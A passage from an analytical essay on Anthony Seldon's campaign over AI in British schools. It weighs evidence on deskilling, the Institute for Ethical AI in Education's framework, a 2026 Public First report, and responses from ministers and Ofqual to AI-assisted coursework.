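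A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that turned up a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
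|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. They seemed to keep some of the gain afterwards, but this apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. As with the hint-giving maths tutor, performance improved while people had the tool and returned to about its starting level without it.

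The trial was small and could have missed a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent figure for the Polish decline is about 0.73, just below that range. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted different things, but it suggests that a decline as large as the Polish one is not inevitable. Training may also matter. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better without it. The sample is tiny, but trainees are more like schoolchildren than experienced doctors are.

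The patient's interest complicates Seldon's question about the surgeon. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, and most patients would accept a slightly deskilled doctor in return for that. Lost skill harms patients when the software fails or gives bad advice. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. That finding is awkward for Seldon, who wanted schools to protect children by teaching them about AI.

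None of these studies tests the broadest part of the infantilisation argument. Bastani's students had six hours of lessons, while Seldon was talking about whole childhoods, and a maths test doesn't measure initiative. Nor did any of the school trials free pupils' afternoons to see if they became happier. The software would change before a trial long enough to find out could finish. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), on trials of a tutor called Medly in GCSE science, explores rapid testing led by practitioners as a way to keep up. Rapid trials suit questions about exam marks, but effects on character take longer to study.

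### Work and meaning

Seldon's fear of dependence extends to adult life, where machines may take people's jobs as well as their skills. In the 2020 book, he asks whether the loss of communities and local jobs matters "if our lives are more convenient", and then asks about a world in which people no longer work. Terry Freedman, reviewing the book for ICT in Education, found it odd that Seldon left both questions unanswered, especially in a "Covid Edition". Freedman thought the answer was a resounding yes, given how much was in the news about lockdown, money worries and mental health.

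The omission is stranger because Seldon had criticised Daniel Susskind for a very similar one. In *A World Without Work*, a January 2020 *New Statesman* review of Susskind's book of the same name, Seldon (2020) praised Susskind for asking what would replace the dignity of work but thought he "falls short on answers". "Strip work away, and what is left?" Seldon wrote. "A life bingeing on box sets and videogames?" He complained that Susskind had barely mentioned relationships, family, adult education, communities, the arts, sport and volunteering, and had wrongly dismissed religion.

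So Seldon had an answer before the second edition came out. It closely matches his list of things he wanted schoolchildren to do with their free hours, which gives his argument for freeing up their time a second purpose. In 2018 he told MPs that few people take up dancing or the piano after 16. If jobs are going to disappear or become dull, adults will need interests they acquired at school.

A list of worthwhile activities is only the start of an answer, though, because work also brings in money and makes people feel needed. Volunteering can provide that feeling, but a pottery class may not. Seldon told the committee that satnavs had "deskilled" London's taxi drivers, and he also used the drivers as an example in his review of Susskind. A driver who has memorised the city's streets still knows them, but he has lost the advantage this knowledge gave him over everyone else, and with it some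 of his pride. More education wouldn't restore either. Susskind has since grown sceptical that education can future-proof people against automation, and was "quite critical" of the idea in a later lecture at Gresham College.

Reiss is more cautious about what AI might do for a good life, which he begins by defining. With the philosopher John White, he argues that schools should prepare students for "autonomous, wholehearted and successful engagement in worthwhile relationships, activities and experiences", and should equip them to help others live that way too. Getting what you want isn't enough, since a person might want only to tidy a bedroom for ever. Like Seldon, Reiss therefore rules out a life spent watching box sets.

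It also puts more weight on choice. Reiss thinks schools should show pupils a range of pursuits and let them decide more for themselves as they grow older, with extra guidance for the youngest. By that standard, an afternoon of sport and public service doesn't increase pupils' autonomy if the school has only replaced one compulsory timetable with another. A morning on the playlist doesn't increase it either, unless pupils gradually take over writing the playlist.

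Reiss doesn't share the contempt for memorising that Seldon and Powell expressed at the hearing. He cites work by Katherine Puddifoot and Cian O'Donnell, who argue that people who rely too much on technology to remember things may miss the insights that come from connecting remembered facts. If they are right, some of the dull work that Seldon wants to speed up is part of how children learn to think.

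Reiss still expects AI to be useful, mostly alongside human teachers, and suspects that pupils with special educational needs may benefit first, because less of each lesson in an ordinary class suits them. Software could slow down for a chemistry student who struggles with the shapes of molecules, and speed up for the calculations she finds easy. Reiss is a trustee of Red Balloon, a charity for children who have stopped going to school because of bullying or other trauma. It teaches some of them online, with qualified teachers, and he can imagine AI adding subjects that those teachers don't know.

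## The ethics of educational AI and Seldon's campaign up to 2026

Seldon believed that the danger of AI lay mostly in bad design, which meant that someone had to make sure schools got good software. In 2018 he founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education with Rose Luckin and Priya Lakhani to work out how. Over the next eight years he also looked for help to head teachers, a movement of parents and entrepreneurs, and eventually the prime minister.

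### The institute and its framework

The institute had close ties to the industry it was judging. Lakhani is the founder and chief executive of CENTURY, a company with an AI learning platform, as CENTURY's *Ethical AI for education report launched* notes. The University of Buckingham's *The Institute for Ethical AI in Education* lists Microsoft, the educational publishers Pearson and McGraw Hill, and the private school group Nord Anglia Education among the funders. It made sense to involve people who build software, because they know a lot about its faults, but these ties are also a reason to look closely at what the institute demanded of sellers.

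The Institute for Ethical AI in Education took a strict position at first. In its interim report of February 2020, it proposed that schools should use AI only where there were clear signs of real benefit, and never where the risks to learners were "at all significant". Smaller risks were acceptable if someone had taken decisive and public steps to reduce them, the benefits outweighed them, and monitoring continued. If monitoring showed that a product no longer met these conditions, the school should improve or end its use of AI.

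Taken literally, this rule would have excluded most products that handle emotional data or pastoral care, because the institute's own list of risks included hackers stealing data on children's emotions and pastoral software missing signs of self-harm. But the institute admitted that it could not yet define a benefit or say how much risk was tolerable, so nobody could have applied the rule. In the foreword, Seldon and his colleagues warned that too much caution could have "tremendous opportunity costs". According to CENTURY, Seldon marked the publication by writing in The Times that AI could make British education the envy of the world.

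The institute then spent most of 2020 consulting. It interviewed experts, held eight round tables, three of them for young people, and brought more than 200 specialists together at an online summit. The result, in March 2021, was *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education*, a checklist for people who choose and use software in schools, colleges and universities. It has nine principles:

| Principle | What a school should do |
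|---|---|
| Educational goals | Name the goal, decide how to measure success, and have the supplier explain how the software achieves it |
| Assessment | Use AI to recognise a wider range of skills, and to study how pupils learn as well as their results |
| Workload | Choose which processes to improve, and check that AI won't undermine or marginalise teachers |
| Equity | Find out how the supplier guards against bias and provides for additional needs, and narrow gaps in pupils' access |
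| Autonomy | Get confirmation that the software doesn't coerce pupils or encourage addiction, and never penalise a pupil for a predicted failure |
| Privacy | Obey data law, justify any surveillance, and give pupils under continuous assessment some spaces free of it |
| Accountability | Protect teachers' authority, and ask whether the supplier sacrificed clear explanations for accuracy |
| Informed participation | Teach pupils about AI, and train staff to question its decisions |
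| Ethical design | Check that the supplier consulted pupils and teachers, used a diverse team and trained its designers in ethics |

Some of this is good advice that a busy head teacher might not think of. The rule about predictions, which came seven months after Ofqual's model had treated forecasts as results, is a sensible response to that sort of mistake. The rule about spaces free of assessment addresses a problem that Seldon had created by proposing to replace final exams with a continuous record.

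The checklist is weaker on dependence than the interim report. Its questions under autonomy cover coercion, addiction, attempts to influence behaviour, and predictions. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish maths trial could have passed all of them, because its fault was giving students the answers. A school would have caught the problem only under the first principle, and only if it had measured success with a test that pupils took without AI.

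The checklist also leaves out the option to stop using a product. Under the checklist, a school that gets poor results should find out why and write an "action plan" for better ones. That is reasonable advice if the product's flaw can be fixed, but it is softer than the interim report's "improved or terminated" and more convenient for a supplier.

The framework was voluntary. The institute urged suppliers to meet its requirements by September 2021 and expected schools to enforce them by refusing to buy from companies that couldn't answer the framework's questions. A year earlier, it had said it might be necessary to "compel ethical action" and had listed regulation and certification among the ways to do so. The University of Buckingham adds a disclaimer that the framework is "not provided as advice" and is not guaranteed to be fit for purpose. The institute had always planned to close after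 two and a half years, so it could not check in September whether suppliers had complied.

A large group of schools might be able to make a supplier disclose information about its product, but a village primary school has little bargaining power and no way to check what a company says about bias in its training data. A bigger problem arose 20 months after the framework, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pupils could sign up on their own phones, and questions for a school's purchasing manager have little effect on a product the school never buys.

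### After ChatGPT

In May 2023, Seldon and other education leaders wrote to The Times saying they didn't trust technology companies to regulate themselves, and that AI was moving too fast for government to give schools the advice they needed. They announced their own body to provide that advice. Seldon set it up with Alex Russell, who leads a multi-academy trust, a group of state schools under one management. According to *Sarah Tucker interviews Sir Anthony Seldon on AI* (Tucker, 2026), the body aims to help schools work together on AI instead of competing, and concentrates on practical help for teachers.

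Advice from fellow teachers suited the problem better than another framework would have, because teachers can revise it each time the software changes, whereas the institute's checklist hasn't changed since 2021. But the advice has no more legal force than the checklist had, and it doesn't change how a chatbot behaves when a pupil uses it at home.

Seldon's language became more alarming as AI spread. In the business newspaper City AM, he called AI a bigger threat than environmental extinction, nuclear war or epidemics. As evidence of dependence, he asks readers to compare how often they used generative AI in the last day with how often they used it two years ago, and he cites studies of medical specialists whose abilities declined as they came to rely on it. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests such a decline, though the newer Norwegian trial found none.

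A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, so it is odd to rank even a serious decline in skill above it. Seldon could say that dependence is more likely because it has already begun, and he hints at this when he describes AI advancing "ever so stealthily". He could also appeal to the risk, raised in the 2018 book, that machines will wipe out humanity. That would justify the ranking if the risk were high enough, but the article is about people losing their initiative, and he doesn't argue that anything worse will happen.

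Seldon's alarm is also older than it seems, since he gave his "sleepwalking" warning when he launched the institute in 2018. Several of his City AM examples have little to do with AI, such as schools that judge pupils only by exams, universities where students barely meet their lecturers, and supermarkets with automatic checkouts. He says people were "sucking humanity out of everyday life" well before AI, and if so, controlling AI would leave most of the problem in place.

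His answer is Gen Evolve, which he describes as a movement of educators, entrepreneurs, health professionals and business leaders. He praises its "blueprint for education" but describes no lessons or results. He then tells his readers in the City of London that every pound they put into such a model is a "down payment" on the next century. The article is partly an appeal for money, and its warning of a threat worse than nuclear war helps it make that appeal.

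Seldon was calmer in March 2026, when he spoke to Tucker for the magazine Finito World. Asked to look 20 years ahead, he imagined historians asking whether education had risen to meet the age of AI or retreated into caution. "I think humans will win," he said. This may seem at odds with the alarm in City AM, but it's possible to think a threat is the worst in the world and still expect to survive it.

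He also told Tucker that "we don't yet have reliable data" and that causes are hard to establish, but he was speaking only about whether heavy reliance on machines stops young people from forming a secure identity. He had just cited Jonathan Haidt, the American psychologist who blames smartphones for much of the rise in teenage mental illness, and said "we can see" from such work that immense damage can be done. That claim was more confident than his admission about the data justified. The Turkish trial provides firmer evidence on learning.

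The interview's most practical idea is that schools should protect screen-free time for reading, reflection, exercise, nature and responsibility. In 2018, Seldon envisaged a virtual teacher that would be available at weekends and in the holidays. He now presents time away from machines as a condition of using them wisely, not as a rejection of AI. A school that followed this advice would have to decide when to switch the software off, which his earlier proposals hardly addressed.

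### The Public First report

Seldon told Tucker that new ideas would not come from central or local government, because politicians were too busy "trying to get headlines the next day". He had also rejected "another top-down reform" in City AM, but in September 2026 he proposed one.

Seldon wrote *Britain's Greatest Education Opportunity Ever*, published by the think tank Public First, with Tim Bunting, an old ally to whom he dedicated the 2020 book. Bunting is a founding partner of Balderton Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. Greensheets describes the pair's view of AI as generally positive. They call it an "unparalleled category of opportunity for learning" that could help disadvantaged pupils, those with special educational needs and the independent-minded.

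Their case rests partly on the poll of 4,000 young people, in which 87 per cent had used an AI tool, rising to 90 per cent among 13 and 14-year-olds. Thirty-eight per cent thought they were better than their teachers at using AI, and two-thirds said it was the job of schools and universities to teach them how to use it. Only 9 per cent believed schools and universities were preparing them "very well" for a future with AI.

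Tes' *AI-savvy students may not see school as 'legitimate use' of time* (2026) leaves "very well" out of the last figure, reporting that fewer than one in ten believe the system is preparing them at all. A pupil who thinks her school is doing a fair job would not be among the 9 per cent. The 87 per cent includes both pupils who tried a chatbot once and those who use one for every essay. The poll is good evidence that AI has reached pupils whether or not schools planned for it, but it can't show whether they are learning more or less as a result.

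Seldon and Bunting say that government and school leaders have largely failed to see how widespread AI is, but school leaders seem to have noticed. Two weeks before the report came out, they told the Commons education committee that they were struggling to respond, according to Tes' *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (2026). Their evidence does support the report's claim that schools are "crying out for trusted guidance". Schools were still asking for guidance three years after Seldon and Russell set up a body to advise them, and five years after the institute's framework, which suggests that voluntary advice had limited reach.

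The report lists the risks of AI as cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool), cheating, misuse of people's data, exploitation, deepfakes, gaps in access between rich and poor, and a "diminishing of the inherent humanity of learning". These cover much of what Seldon had worried about since 2018, and the last echoes the word "diminish" in the 2020 subtitle. The tone is much milder than in City AM, perhaps because it is hard to persuade ministers to adopt a technology while calling it a bigger threat than nuclear war.

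The ten-point plan starts with a "landmark speech" by the prime minister before the end of 2026. Seldon and Bunting argue that education policy changes only when a prime minister personally makes it a priority, and Seldon, who has spent decades writing about prime ministers, is well placed to judge. The speech would also attract publicity. His March and September positions can be compatible if teachers supply the ideas and the prime minister makes room for them, but he would need to explain what would stop central government from taking over.

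Seldon and Bunting next propose a "rapid response unit" to take temporary charge of AI in education. Lucas (2026), in *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report*, says responsibility would be "stripped" from the department and given to a unit under an outside expert, while Greensheets places the unit inside the department. Either way, the aim is to take AI in education away from the officials who now handle it. Seldon and Bunting wanted the unit running by 1 November, less than six weeks after they published. The government doesn't appear to have met that deadline. The deadline for the speech is the end of December.

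They also want Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, to downgrade schools and colleges without an effective AI strategy. This would get schools' attention, but it would also give head teachers a reason to write the strategy that inspectors liked, and Seldon had complained in City AM about a school system that prioritises "robotic checklists". Much would depend on what inspectors counted as effective. A primary school might decide, after looking at the evidence, to use AI only for pupils who need extra practice and keep it out of most lessons. The threat of a downgrade would make schools think about AI if inspectors accepted that as a strategy. Otherwise, it would push AI into classrooms before anyone had shown that it helped the children there.

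The most interesting proposal is "two-lane" assessment, in which pupils would take a small number of secure, supervised exams at important points in their education, while AI would help to evaluate their understanding continuously. In 2018 Seldon expected continuous assessment to replace the final exam. Keeping some exams is a significant retreat from that view, and a sensible one, because a supervised exam is now one of the few ways to find out what a pupil can do without AI.

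The second lane has a difficulty that the first avoids. If the continuous evaluation counts towards a grade, pupils have a reason to let AI do the work that another AI will assess. Schools could prevent this with software that records each step of pupils' work, but that would bring back the surveillance that worried the institute in 2021. If the evaluation doesn't count, it can still help teachers find gaps in understanding, but universities and employers will look only at the exams, and schools will go on teaching to them.

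### The government and the exams regulator

According to Greensheets, a government spokesperson responded to the report by saying that AI presented "significant opportunities and challenges" and that a refreshed curriculum would emphasise spoken language, mathematical literacy, digital skills and the ability to spot disinformation. The reply was polite but didn't address the unit, the inspections or the two lanes.

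The new education secretary was Lucy Powell, the MP who had warned Seldon in 2018 that schools would fill any time they saved with more rote learning, and she was now in a position to act on that concern. In *Education Secretary speech at CST Conference 2026*, given to school leaders on 15 October, Powell promised to "widen the narrow view of what good is" and to put technical and vocational qualifications on a par with academic ones. She saw opportunities in AI for children's learning and for staff workloads, but said it raised "big questions too, questions I intend to answer", so she seemed unlikely to hand the subject to an outside expert.

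Other ministers had different emphases. The schools minister, Georgia Gould, defended plans to get more pupils studying the arts by citing the need for "human skills" in a world of AI, as Whittaker (2026) reports in *Human skills matter 'deeply' in a world of AI, says minister*. Seldon had made much the same argument to MPs in 2018. In November a minister went much further than Powell had, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*. The two positions are compatible if the objection is to ordinary chatbots and the opportunity lies in software built for teaching, a distinction the Turkish trial roughly supports. Schools that had begged for clearer guidance in September could reasonably want ministers to explain this.

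Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, was the most forceful official speaker on the subject. On 16 October, a day after Powell spoke at the same conference, he warned against "undiscriminating" use of AI and called the outsourcing of students' thinking an "assault" on human potential. He compared it with the harm done by giving young people unlimited smartphone access, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against 'undiscriminating' AI use in schools* (2026).

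Bauckham had been building up to this all year. In January he told MPs that AI was not good enough to mark exams alone, and that he had "signalled" his "anxiety" to ministers about extended-writing coursework (Schools Week, *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*). In a summer speech he promised "far, far more scrutiny" of plans for written coursework in reformed qualifications, including V levels, new vocational courses due to start in 2027 (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

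He explained the practical problem in November, in an article for Schools Week called *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026). In subjects such as A-level English and history, pupils still write long pieces without supervision. Teachers now have to look for a style that doesn't sound like the pupil, a sudden rise in quality, or an essay much longer than they expected, then decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to report to the exam board. Seldon had promised that AI would relieve teachers of marking, but here it has given them the extra work of checking for cheating, and a wrong accusation could seriously harm an honest pupil who has improved.

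Bauckham and Seldon agree on more than their reputations suggest. What Bauckham calls an "assault" on human potential is close to what Seldon means by infantilisation. Both want supervised exams and draw lessons from the harm they think smartphones have done. Their main disagreement is that Seldon thinks schools will fail children by moving too slowly, while Bauckham is more worried that they will adopt AI without asking whether it makes pupils think. A regulator has good reason to be cautious, because he is responsible for grades that people have to trust, and Ofqual saw in 2020 how quickly people can lose that trust.

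They differ most sharply over work done outside the exam hall. Bauckham wants to reduce the risk from unsupervised writing, while Seldon and Bunting would rely on continuous evaluation for everything beyond a few exams. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because Bauckham objected in January to AI as the sole marker, and the second lane is meant to be "AI-supported", so a teacher could still make the final judgement. Ofqual could test the idea by running both lanes for the same pupils and comparing the continuous record with their supervised exam results before letting the record count towards a grade.
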